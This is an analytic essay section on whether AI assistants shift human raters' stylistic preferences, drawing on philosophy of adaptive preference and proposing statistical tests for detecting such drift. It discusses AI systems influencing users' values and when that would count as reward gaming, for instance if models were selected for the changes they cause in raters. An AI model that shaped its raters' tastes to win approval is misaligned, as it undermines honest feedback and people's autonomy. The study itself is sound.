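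### The raters of a fixed date

Gaming is easier to define if the standard is the taste of raters at a particular date, such as the month before ChatGPT's release. Later approval then counts only if those earlier raters would have given it too. In the two-style example, the output's score rose a lot by the raters' current taste but fell slightly by their original taste, so under this definition the whole gain came from changing the raters.

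An obvious objection to fixing the standard at people's first reactions is that every acquired taste would then count as an error. Few people enjoy coffee, opera or the late novels of Henry James at first.

Any baseline date is also somewhat arbitrary. Raters in 2022 had spent years reading slides, office emails and web pages written to rank well in search engines, and this had shaped their taste too. The only special thing about their taste is that ChatGPT can't have caused it, which makes it a useful baseline for measuring whether taste has changed but doesn't make it correct.

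One compromise comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, cited in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026). He argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. If a reader's taste for bullets has grown from one point to two, weighting past and present equally would give 1.5. This softens the objection about coffee. But it reduces the weight of a new taste by the same amount whether someone studied opera for years or gave in to an advertising campaign, and most people would want to treat those two cases differently.

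### How the taste came about

The best-known example of a preference that is suspect because of how it formed comes from a fable. A hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), calls this adaptive preference formation and uses it against utilitarians who judge outcomes by whether people get what they want. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems harmless, but he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason to withhold them.

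The fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Readers who come to like an assistant's style are somewhat different, because their taste adapts to what they are given rather than to what they can't have. Both kinds of adaptation happen if one style crowds out the rest. If nearly every text had bullets and readers concluded that long paragraphs had always been tiresome, their approval would be a poor reason for letting those paragraphs disappear.

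Elster does not object to every adjustment to circumstances. He approves of character planning, in which people recognize that their options are limited and deliberately learn to want what they can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never finds a satisfactory way to separate this from sour grapes:

- Both processes have causes, so having a cause can't be the fault.
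- People also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks those desires suspect, so being unconscious can't be the fault either.
- Elster also suggests that in character planning, preferences about one's own preferences do the shaping. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and also wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. She hardly governs herself better if the wish to obey wins.

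Colburn's test is whether the influence was covert, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. Presumably the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour once he saw why he believed it. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way.

It is unclear whether a taste acquired from an assistant would fail Colburn's test. The mere exposure effect is stronger when people don't recognize what they have seen, and hardly anyone in Yakura and colleagues' guessing game noticed the chatbot's choice of words. But even if people usually miss such an influence, it may not depend on their missing it. A reader might learn exactly why they like short paragraphs and still like them.

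In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. For her, the legitimacy of a change depends on how it happens, not on the value that results. Her examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and listens attentively for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches one video about jazz after another because a recommender system keeps offering them.

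Ammann distinguishes these cases mainly by how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but the cult took most of that control away from Elsa. Finley's case is unclear. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't set out to love jazz, and the recommender served its owner's commercial interests.

An assistant's readers are probably most like Finley, but with somewhat less control. Finley can close the app, while readers also meet the assistant's style in colleagues' emails and on web pages, often without knowing where it came from. The stakes are also lower for readers, since a fondness for bullet points won't dominate anyone's life. We can't judge whether a taste is good by whether it was acquired legitimately, since Elsa might hear everything in jazz that Daniel does.

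### Better and worse judges

Hume spends most of his essay arguing that some people's feelings about literature deserve more trust than others', even though beauty exists only in the mind. He says that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is like calling a molehill as high as a mountain. For Hume, the standard is the joint verdict of good judges, who have strong sense and delicacy of taste, have practised judging, have compared many works and are free of prejudice.

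Hume's standard of taste, the shared verdict of good judges, would be circular if we could recognize good judges only by their liking for good books. Hume answers that whether someone has the qualities of a good judge is a question of fact, and he illustrates one of them, delicacy, with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A developer could check raters similarly by planting a small flaw in an answer and seeing who notices it.

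Hume would not treat every change in raters' taste as corruption. He thought a first reading was too hurried and confused to trust, so a rater who changes their mind after reading a hundred answers may be correcting a mistake. He also thought that florid, superficial writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Meskin and colleagues expected much the same of Kinkade's cottage paintings.

An annotator who has read ten thousand answers has had both practice and exposure, and either could explain a change in their taste. Hume's idea of comparison helps to tell the two apart. He considered anyone who had never compared different kinds of beauty "totally unqualified" to judge. By that measure, an annotator who has read ten thousand answers in only one style has had rather narrow training.

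Hume thought that many differences in taste need no correcting. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person likes concise, energetic prose, and another likes it rich and ornate. Hume called such preferences innocent and saw no standard that could decide between them. A shift in preference from paragraphs to bullets could well be a difference of this kind, in which case it would be neither a decline nor an improvement.

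Because good judges are hard to identify, Hume also relied on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London. Hume thought fashion or authority could keep a bad poet popular for a while, but later readers and foreigners would see the faults.

This argument assumes that later readers judge independently. If they admire Homer partly because teachers and publishers kept putting him in front of them, their agreement is weaker evidence of his quality. Cutting's experiments with Impressionist paintings raise the same doubt about museums and art books. Cutting thinks exposure helps to keep a canon in place but does not explain how it formed. He attributes its formation mainly to early purchases by collectors, bequests to museums and the publicity that followed. He left quality out of his account because he had no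 way to measure it.

Popularity can also depend heavily on chance. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* describes an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which more than 14,000 people could listen to unknown songs, rate them and download them. Some chose without seeing other people's choices. The rest were split into eight groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. In all eight groups, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who chose independently, and different groups had different hits. The songs that independent listeners liked best never did very badly, and those they liked least never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The experiment involved social influence rather than mere exposure, but it suggests that a style's popularity can show that it is better than the worst rivals, though not that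 it is better than other decent ones.

Nanay argued that exposure would threaten the idea of real aesthetic quality only if it made people like whole styles, not just particular works. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* replies that it is troubling enough if crowds visit the *Mona Lisa* because they have seen so many copies, whatever they think of other portraits from the period. Nanay's condition is the relevant one for assistants, because readers keep meeting the same style in new texts. Monahan and colleagues' experiments with ideographs and polygons suggest that liking can spread from things people have seen to similar new ones. If this also happens with prose, the long popularity of an assistant's style would be weak evidence of its quality.

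Hume's test could still work with readers whose tastes AI hasn't shaped. But more than a billion people use AI, and the leading assistants write much alike, so a developer may soon have trouble finding such readers.

### Three readers

Suppose a developer sees that Irene, Paul and Joan each approved of 60% of its assistant's answers two years ago and approve of 75% of very similar answers now.

Irene's assistant writes dense prose, which she found hard at first. She has learned to see how the order of clauses builds an argument, and she notices when a single qualification changes a claim. Paul's assistant writes smooth, bland prose. He once had no opinion of it, and now he finds it comfortable because he is used to it. Joan's colleagues, newspapers and textbooks have adopted one style, and for years she has read almost nothing else. An older essay now seems badly written to her.

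| | Irene (hears more in a hard style) | Paul (used to a bland style) | Joan (has lost contact with alternatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would endorse the change on learning its cause | Probably | Perhaps, with a shrug | Probably |
| Notices finer differences than before | Yes | No | Only within the one style |
| Still has contact with alternatives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone aimed at the change | Perhaps | No | No |

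Asking people whether they endorse the change doesn't distinguish Irene from Joan, though it is the most natural test. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, discusses Robert Young's version of the test, in which a desire is your own if you still identify with it after learning what produced it. Christman objects that strong enough conditioning could also produce the identification. Joan's case is a mild, accidental version of this. She learns that she likes the style because she has read so little else, and she is glad, since everything else looks worse to her. Checking that the taste fits the rest of her character wouldn't help either because, as Christman points out, someone could manipulate an entire life coherently. A developer should take it seriously if readers are dismayed to learn why their taste changed, but their contentment would show much less.

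Finer discrimination does separate Irene from Paul, but her own account of what she hears isn't enough to establish it, because expectations can produce such accounts. In a wine experiment described in *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment*, people given white wine dyed red described it almost entirely in words for red wine. In another, tasters called the same wine complex and balanced when they believed it was a great wine, and simple and faulty when they believed it was a table wine. To show that she discriminates more finely, Irene would have to find planted flaws without being told there were any.

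Even proof that someone has become better at noticing differences doesn't establish what anyone should prefer. In Hume's story, one man detected leather in the wine and the other detected iron, yet both called it good. Joan might similarly become an expert in tiny differences between bulleted answers.

Joan lacks contact with alternatives. She could read the older essays in any library, but access is not enough. Like the fox, she thinks little of what she no longer gets, so a developer can learn almost nothing from her approval about whether she would be better off with something else. Such contact is a matter of degree, because nobody keeps up with every style.

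Gaming, in the everyday sense, suggests a strategy, so the closest test is whether anyone aimed at the change. But good teachers aim to change their pupils' taste, and nobody aimed at what happened to Joan. Intention helps settle who is to blame, but matters much less to what the approval is worth. AI researchers also call it gaming when nobody intends anything and training reinforces behaviour that exploits a flaw in the score. Ordinary preference tuning gives an answer no direct credit for shifting later raters' taste, so drift like Paul's or Joan's would not count as gaming in that sense either.

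Most model-induced drift does not seem to be gaming, though it would become gaming if developers started to reward or select models for the changes they cause in raters. Even if nobody has cheated, the rise from 60% to 75% is not evidence of better writing in Paul's case or Joan's, and a developer who reports it as progress is mistaken. In Irene's case the developer can fairly claim some success, though the approval figure alone would not show it. The evidence is what she can now notice, together with the fact that she still reads other things.

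### Governing changes in taste

Some researchers would make the management of such changes a central goal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably affect what people want. Alignment, the effort to make AI act as people would wish, should therefore include governing how people's wishes develop. They divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values) and propose that a system should improve people's well-being only within five constraints:

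- **Inner coherence:** it should not set the layers against each other.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should not regret the result afterwards.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not change preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not worsen factual errors that shape what people want.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is of what people want, the more it should keep their options open.

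Some of these constraints apply fairly directly to taste. If a reader chooses faulty advice on sleep because they like bullet points, a short-term want conflicts with a practical goal, and the coherence constraint would count this against the choice. The last constraint would favour keeping Joan in touch with other styles. None of the five measures whether someone has become a better judge, so they would give Irene little credit for what she has learned.

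In its basic form, the endorsement constraint has the same weakness as the test above. Kanwal and Tran assess the whole period by the preferences people hold at the end of it, when Joan is content. They mention that a developer could instead require endorsement over a longer window, but this would help only if the window included a time before her taste changed.

The constraint on influence compares people's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline:

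gap at time t = distance between average preferences with the system and under the baseline

Every gap must stay below one limit, and the sum of all the gaps must stay below another. Suppose a reader's taste for bullets would have stayed at 1 point, but an assistant raises it to 1.2 in the first year and it stays there. The gap is 0.2 every year, so the sum reaches 1 after five years and 2 after ten. Any lasting change, including Irene's, will eventually exceed a fixed limit on the sum. As written, the limit on each gap restricts only its size, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. An overnight jump to 1.2 and a gradual rise to 1.2 would both pass or both fail.

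Much therefore depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. A good tutor would probably have changed Irene's taste too, so her gap might be small when measured against a tutor.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are not the only reasonable ones, and that nobody can decide which changes are improvements without making a moral judgement. They also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. This seems sensible, since few people would want an assistant to have a full model of their inner life just to keep it from overusing bullet points. The proposal lets developers state their choice precisely, but they still have to choose among answers like the four above.

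### The risk of holding taste in place

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on Kanwal and Tran's proposal but worry more about the opposite mistake. Assistants that keep serving the values people used to hold may stop people from changing when they have good reason to.

Their mathematical model has three moving parts: a user's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that would best suit current social conditions. At each step,

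change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull on the user, w is how fast the user learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. Because M follows V with a delay, the assistant always pulls users back towards their own past. If E moves at a steady speed v, users end up behind it by

lag = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

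With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), users lag 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. An assistant that updated its picture fully at every step (λ = 1) would cut the lag to 22.

Users may not notice the problem because, in the model, they rely on the assistant as long as it matches their values, even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. The lag can also slow society as a whole if institutions follow what people value. When institutions respond to people as fast as people learn, conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would, even if assistants have no influence. With the default settings, they change at a third of the speed they otherwise would.

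These results come from algebra and simulation, without data on people, and they depend on there being a best set of values to keep up with. That is plausible for some social norms, for instance when a new technology makes an old rule harmful. The best taste in prose for 2030 is much harder to identify, and if there isn't one, a reader whose taste lags behind loses nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's pull when users are far from E, but someone would have to know what E is.

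The warning is still a reason not to fix the standard at one date. A developer who tuned every future model on ratings from 2022 would ignore readers who have learned something since then, as Irene has, and readers who now use different devices or read for different purposes.

Faster updating helps in this model, but it could worsen drift that AI assistants cause. In these equations, each assistant pulls its user only towards that user's own past. A real assistant may pull all its users towards its own style, and a developer who quickly retrained it on what those users now approve of would reinforce the change. Developers therefore need to know why raters' taste has changed before they decide how closely to follow it.

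## How taste drift could be detected

Approval scores alone can't show whether raters' taste has changed, because later raters also judge later answers. Better answers raise approval and higher expectations lower it, so steady approval can hide large changes in both. On Chatbot Arena, for example, voters compare two answers and can choose one, call a tie, or mark both as bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that voters marked both as bad 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024. Yet the models had improved so much that an average model from August 2024 should score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. If voters' standards had stayed the same, they would presumably have marked both as bad far less often in August 2024.

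### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues checked this with 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that stayed the same, because the company offered them as fixed versions or because their files were public. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose in all of them, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

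Harder questions explain little of this, since the share rose by 1.30 points a month even for easy questions in English. A change in who votes can't explain all of it either, because votes from the same internet address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Several people may share an address, though. People who joined later were also harsher on their first recorded vote, so they seem to have started with higher standards.

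This is strong evidence that raters can change while models stay the same, but it doesn't show that they gave more weight to any style. When voters in 2024 did choose one answer, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. That share had dropped by several points during 2023, based on far fewer votes. A steady share doesn't show that taste was steady, because a growing taste for bullets would help strong and weak models alike if both used bullets. The site's log contains no text, but it records the length of every answer, so researchers could use it to estimate how much weight voters gave to length each month.

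The shift was similar for nearly all the models, so Chen and colleagues could estimate it from some pairs and subtract it from others. This cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A change in taste for a particular style would have to appear after this subtraction, as a rise or fall limited to models that write in that style.

Health researchers call this kind of problem response shift. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of someone who rates their chronic pain at 7 out of 10, suffers a kidney stone, and then rates the same chronic pain at 5. This is recalibration, a change in the standard people use to choose a number, and Arena's voters seem to have done something similar. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists two other forms. In reprioritization, which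 includes taste drift, one component of what people rate comes to matter more or less to them. In reconceptualization, people change their understanding of what they are rating.

### What repeated judgements can show

Comparing two answers removes much of the effect of recalibration, because a harsher rater marks both down. To allow for a change in taste, the Bradley–Terry formula needs a weight that depends on the date:

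P(a over b at time t) = σ(q_a − q_b + w_t × (x_a − x_b))

Here q is an answer's quality, x is a feature of its style (say, 1 if it has bullets and 0 if it doesn't), and w_t is raters' taste for that feature at time t. The expression in brackets after σ is a's lead over b in points. If people judge the same two answers at two dates, quality stays the same and cancels out:

change in a's lead = (later taste − earlier taste) × (x_a − x_b)

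Comparing judgements of the same answers at different dates shows how much taste has changed. If the answers also change, a larger lead in the ratings could come from better answers rather than a change in taste. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes a similar test for patients, which checks whether one area of health affects their overall rating differently over time.

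The same data can't reveal how much of the lead was taste to begin with. Add a constant to taste at every date, subtract it from the quality of every bulleted answer, and all the probabilities stay the same. Suppose that a bulleted answer beats a plain one 52% of the time in 2023 and 60% of the time in 2026. Its lead has grown from 0.08 to 0.41 points, and at least two accounts fit perfectly:

| | Quality advantage of bullets | Taste for bullets in 2023 | Taste for bullets in 2026 |
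|---|---|---|---|
| Raters acquired a taste | 0 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Raters lost a prejudice | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0 |

If raters come to prefer bulleted advice, either they have grown fond of bullets that add nothing or they have stopped undervaluing bullets that always helped. Votes can show that taste changed but not which taste was right, however many a developer collects. Evidence about quality has to come from something other than approval, such as a test of whether people who read the bulleted advice remember more of it.

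*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a general condition for separating items' scores from the weights on features. One score has to be fixed, and the features must carry information beyond which items are competing. Li and colleagues estimated a weight for length using whole models as the competing items, and a model's answers vary in length from one question to the next. By contrast, a saved answer with bullets has them in every comparison, so their appeal can't be separated from the answer's quality.

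The formula also assumes that quality stays the same. Advice on choosing a phone goes out of date, and bullets may become more useful if people start reading on smaller screens. Sleep advice would be a safer subject, but the formula would still count a real change in the usefulness of bullets as a change in taste.

### A hypothetical anchor set

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after training meant to make them less so. George Howard and his colleagues suspected that the training had changed what people counted as dogmatic. They proposed a "then-test", which asks people after the training to rate how dogmatic they had been before it, using their current standard. A then-test depends on memory, but an assistant's old answers still exist, so raters can judge them again.

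Suppose a developer has an anchor set of archived pairs from 2023. In each pair, both answers have the same content, but one uses bullets and the other plain prose. All the results here are invented:

| Raters | Chose bullets in 2023 | Chose bullets in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took part that year | 52% | 60% |
| Those who took part in both years | 52% | 55% |

The returning raters changed by 3 points. If everyone from 2023 would have changed by the same amount, the other 5 points come from a change in who was rating. If half of the 2026 raters are new, the new ones must have chosen bullets 65% of the time.

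Taste drift could account for more than the 3 points. The new raters' taste may have changed before they joined, much as Arena's newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Alternatively, the developer may have recruited younger people who had always liked bullets. The results from returning raters could also be misleading, because people who had grown tired of AI prose may have declined to come back.

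A new group of raters, matched to the 2023 group on age, education and country, would help. If they chose bullets 55% of the time, the developer's change in recruitment would probably explain the other 5 points. If they chose bullets 60% of the time, the change in recruitment would be a poor explanation, and the returning raters' tastes would seem unusually stable.

### How many judgements it takes

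For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each wave of rating needs about

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

independent judgements, where p is the average share of choices for bullets and d is the size of the change. The 8-point change needs about 600 per wave and the 3-point change about 4,300. Small changes are expensive to detect because the number depends on the square of d.

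Twenty judgements from one person provide less information than one judgement each from twenty people. If each person makes 20 judgements, and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, a study needs nearly twice as many judgements as it would if each came from a different person. Detecting a 3-point change then takes about 8,400 judgements per wave, from 420 people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add that annotators who work under the same conditions may lean the same way, which reduces the effective sample size further.

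Some weeks are also unusual for everyone. When Chen and colleagues accounted for this, the standard error of their main estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, rose from 0.07 to 0.18. A developer who collects each wave in a single week could easily mistake an odd week for a trend.

The test needs fewer judgements if the same raters return and are reasonably consistent. When the same people judge the same pairs twice, the number of repeated judgements needed is roughly 7.85 × f ÷ d², where f is the share of choices that flip and d is the change to be detected. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests a rough value of 32% for f. Ten people judged 75 pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. At that rate, detecting a 3-point change would take about 2,800 repeated judgements, before any allowance for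 several judgements coming from the same person.

A flipped choice is therefore very weak evidence of drift. Among 1,000 repeated judgements, 175 flips towards bullets and 145 away from them would produce the 3-point change, which reflects only the difference of 30 flips. A developer should repeat some pairs within a few days to measure raters' ordinary inconsistency, and compare it with the changes over three years.

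People are inconsistent about more serious matters too. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in each of three to five sessions. Within about two weeks, participants changed 6–20% of their answers on average, and did so more often when the case was difficult. Some also came to consider fewer of the patients' characteristics, so repeating a task may change how people do it. An anchor study should therefore include people who haven't seen the pairs before.

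Surveying raters more than twice would help distinguish a lasting change in taste from a temporary one. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a study of changing preferences, people rated the same 52 items in seven surveys. A similar panel that rated prose could show whether a taste for bullet points grew steadily or rose and fell.

### Keeping the conditions the same

Small changes in how a developer collects ratings can look like changes in taste. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare routes in a simple driving game whose scoring stayed the same. People's preferences changed when they saw extra information on the screen or were trained in how to judge the routes, and in some cases when only the question was reworded. The later wave of an anchor study should therefore reuse the original screen, instructions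 and question, even if the developer has since found better ones.

Public voting sites often change these conditions. LMArena (2025), as the organization behind Chatbot Arena was then called, made two changes that had nothing to do with taste. In May 2025 it introduced an interface that let people continue a conversation after voting, with two new models responding and the winning answer as context. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, partly because they were continuing from other models' answers. LMArena also replaced the program that sorts questions into categories, and the share of questions in its "instruction following" category fell sharply.

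If a developer filters the data more strictly between waves, that could create an even larger change than the 8 points in the example. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed very inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

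### Tracing the change to AI

An anchor set can show that taste has changed, but not that AI caused the change. The most direct way to test the cause is to control what people read. Chen and colleagues propose having people use stronger or weaker AI for the same tasks, then rate the same saved answers, with a later follow-up to check whether any effect lasts. To test taste, researchers could vary the AI's style instead of its strength. For eight weeks, half of the participants might use an assistant that answers in bullets, while the rest use one that gives the same content in paragraphs, and then everyone would judge the anchor set. With 20 judgements each, about 420 people per group could be enough to detect a 3-point difference.

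If the bullet group liked bullets more, the assistant's style must have caused the difference. A null result would be harder to interpret, because eight weeks may be too short and participants would still read other AI text at work and online. Chatbot Arena works as a much weaker version of this experiment because the site, not the voter, chooses which models the voter sees. Seeing a stronger model in one round did not make voters harsher in the next, but this shows only that a single encounter has no immediate effect of this kind.

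Staggered access would allow a longer test outside the laboratory. An employer could give half of its offices an assistant in January and the other half in July. Suppose that by June the share of choices favouring bullets had risen from 52% to 56% in the early offices and from 52% to 53% in the others. The estimated effect would be 3 points, provided that taste would otherwise have changed equally in both. Estimating a difference between two changes takes twice as many judgements as estimating a single difference, or about 8,700 for each group in each wave. If staff in the two halves emailed each other, the late offices would also encounter the assistant's style, and the estimate would be too low.

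A national ban on an AI assistant could also help detect taste drift if it lasted long enough. Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 lasted only about four weeks. Longer bans often leave people with a local assistant, which may write in much the same way.

Researchers can also compare people whose use of AI grew a lot with people whose use grew little, for example among the raters whom Kirk and colleagues retested. If taste changed more among those whose use grew most, that would be some evidence that using AI changes taste. But people who come to like AI's style for some other reason may use AI more as a result.

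The synthetic-control method that Yakura and colleagues applied to "delve" in podcasts could in principle forecast taste as well. Researchers would predict the taste for bullet points from tastes that AI has not affected, such as a liking for footnotes, and compare the prediction with the taste they measured. This would require regular measurements of all these tastes for years before ChatGPT. Old podcast episodes provide such a record for word use, but there seems to be no equivalent for taste in prose.

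### Other explanations

Returning raters are three years older in 2026 than they were in 2023, so comparing their ratings over time can't separate the effects of ageing from those of the date. Comparing 30-year-olds in 2023 with 30-year-olds in 2026 holds age constant, but the two groups were born in different years and may have learned to read on different devices. No analysis can fully separate the effects of age, date and birth year without an added assumption, because any two of them determine the third. Three years of ageing probably has little effect on a preference for bullet points.

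The date is a bigger problem, because AI reached most people at about the same time, and other influences on taste changed over the same years. In the Arena data, the average strength of the models was almost perfectly correlated with the date (0.99), so Chen and colleagues can't tell whether better AI raised voters' standards or something else did. Comparing groups with different exposure at the same date avoids this problem, so the experiment and staggered access are better than a before-and-after comparison.

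Raters' working conditions can also change. A tired rater may prefer bullet points because they are easier to skim, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually lack information about workload, breaks and what the rater has already seen. These datasets often include the time of each judgement but don't reliably identify the rater, so researchers can't tell whether individual raters have changed or different people are doing the rating.

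Some raters may also ask a chatbot to choose for them. Suppose returning raters still prefer bullets 52% of the time when they choose for themselves, but a tenth of their votes in 2026 come from chatbots that choose bullets 82% of the time. The recorded share would rise to 55%, the same 3-point increase as in the example. Supervised sessions would prevent this, at some expense.

People who have had no contact with AI would make the best comparison group, but few are left. Only about 11 of the 530 raters retested in 2025 had never used a language model, and such people may be unusual in other ways. The experiment with two styles doesn't need them, because everyone in it uses AI and only the style differs. It compares the effects of the two styles, so it can't show what people's taste would have been without AI.

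### Archived votes

A developer can start with existing data. In July 2023, LMSYS (2023), the research organization that then ran Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with people's votes. LMArena released another 140,000 from April to July 2025, also with the full text. Researchers could take pairs of responses from 2023 that have nearly the same content but different layouts, and ask people to judge them today.

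These votes have two weaknesses as a baseline. First, even the earliest were cast after ChatGPT's release, so some voters had already used it for months. Second, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that people voted on answers to their own prompts and that prompts almost never recur. Most archived pairs therefore have one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, while a new rater would be judging answers to a stranger's question. To estimate how much this matters, researchers could have people vote on answers to their own new questions, then have strangers judge the same answers.

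It would be easier to estimate the weight on each style feature in both archives and compare them, without collecting new judgments. LMArena found these weights fairly stable within its 2025 data, but those data cover only three months. Over longer periods, changes in the mix of models can distort the comparison. In the 2025 votes, Liu (2026) found that the weight on length fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in contests between closely matched models. If LMArena now pairs models more evenly than it did in 2023, voters could seem to have lost their taste for long answers when only the pairings had changed.

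A second archive would help rule out changes peculiar to one site. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studies Compar:IA, a voting site supported by the French government that opened to the public in October 2024. Bold text and varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with votes there. If the weight on bold text rose on both sites over the same years, a new interface on one of them would be an unlikely cause. Arena's published leaderboard history can't show which features people rewarded, because it contains models' scores rather than individual votes.

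Fixing one model's score does not solve the problem either. LMArena compares scores over time by always giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114, but voters' tastes can still change. If people came to like Mixtral's style less, every other model's score would rise, even if those models had not changed.

### Old reward models

A reward model trained in 2023 and never updated is a rough record of its raters' taste. It can estimate how those raters would have judged pairs they never saw. If it predicts that they would have chosen bulleted answers in 52% of the comparisons in an anchor set, and people now choose them in 60%, taste may have changed.

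Lower accuracy alone would not show that tastes have drifted. A reward model often does worse on new answers because they are unlike its training data, so the test should use answers from the period when that data was collected. People may also have become less consistent. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each participant's choices in each session and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, even within two weeks. The useful sign of drift is an error in a consistent direction, such as underestimating how often people choose answers with bullets, that the same model did not make on votes from 2023.

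A developer can also compare the old reward model with a newer one, but only if it trained both in the same way, on ratings from similar people who followed the same instructions. Otherwise the models may disagree for reasons unrelated to time. The old model also makes mistakes, so it is better for choosing which pairs to show people again than for replacing their judgments.

### Tests of measurement invariance

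Psychologists have a formal test for whether a questionnaire still measures the same thing at a later date. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* explains that without this property, known as measurement invariance, a change in scores may come from the questions and not from the people. Suppose raters score each answer for accuracy, clarity and layout, and all three scores partly reflect an overall approval that nobody observes directly:

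score on a question = intercept + loading × overall approval + error

The loading is how strongly the score follows overall approval, and the intercept is the score when overall approval is zero. *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* describes four levels of invariance:

- **Configural:** the questions reflect the same underlying qualities at each date.
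- **Weak:** the loadings also stay the same.
- **Strong:** the intercepts stay the same too, which is necessary for comparing averages over time.
- **Strict:** the amount of random error also stays the same.

If people in 2026 give higher scores for layout than people with the same overall approval did in 2023, the intercept for layout has risen and strong invariance fails. Psychologists usually treat such a failure as a nuisance, but here it would suggest where taste has changed. The failure could also mean that people now understand the word "layout" differently. If all three intercepts rose in proportion to their loadings, the change would look the same as a rise in overall approval, and the test would miss it.

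Invariance tests can detect when annotators interpret the same term differently, which repeated judgements cannot. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent from one session to the next, so repeating the items would not reveal the difference.

### Following drift without explaining it

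Some methods adapt to a change in preferences without identifying its cause. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula vary with time and give older votes less influence in training. A vote from time t has the weight

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a value they used in several experiments, a vote about 14 steps older than the newest counts half as much. As γ approaches 1, all votes count equally and the method becomes ordinary preference tuning.

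Tests of the new method used Llama 2, a 2023 language model, and artificial changes in preference. In one test, simulated raters moved gradually from typical American opinions to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. In another, one reward model replaced another partway through the data. When preferences changed sharply and recently, ordinary training predicted current preferences as much as 20% less accurately than the new method. When nothing changed, the two did about equally well. Because no real person's preferences changed in these experiments, they show that the method can follow a change but not that people's tastes change this way.

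The method could also help detect change with little effort. If giving old votes less weight makes recent votes easier to predict, something has changed, though it may be the questions, the answers or who the raters are rather than anyone's taste. Using the method to train the next assistant is riskier, because Son and colleagues treat present preferences as the target regardless of what produced them. If earlier assistants had caused the change, the method would speed up the feedback loop.
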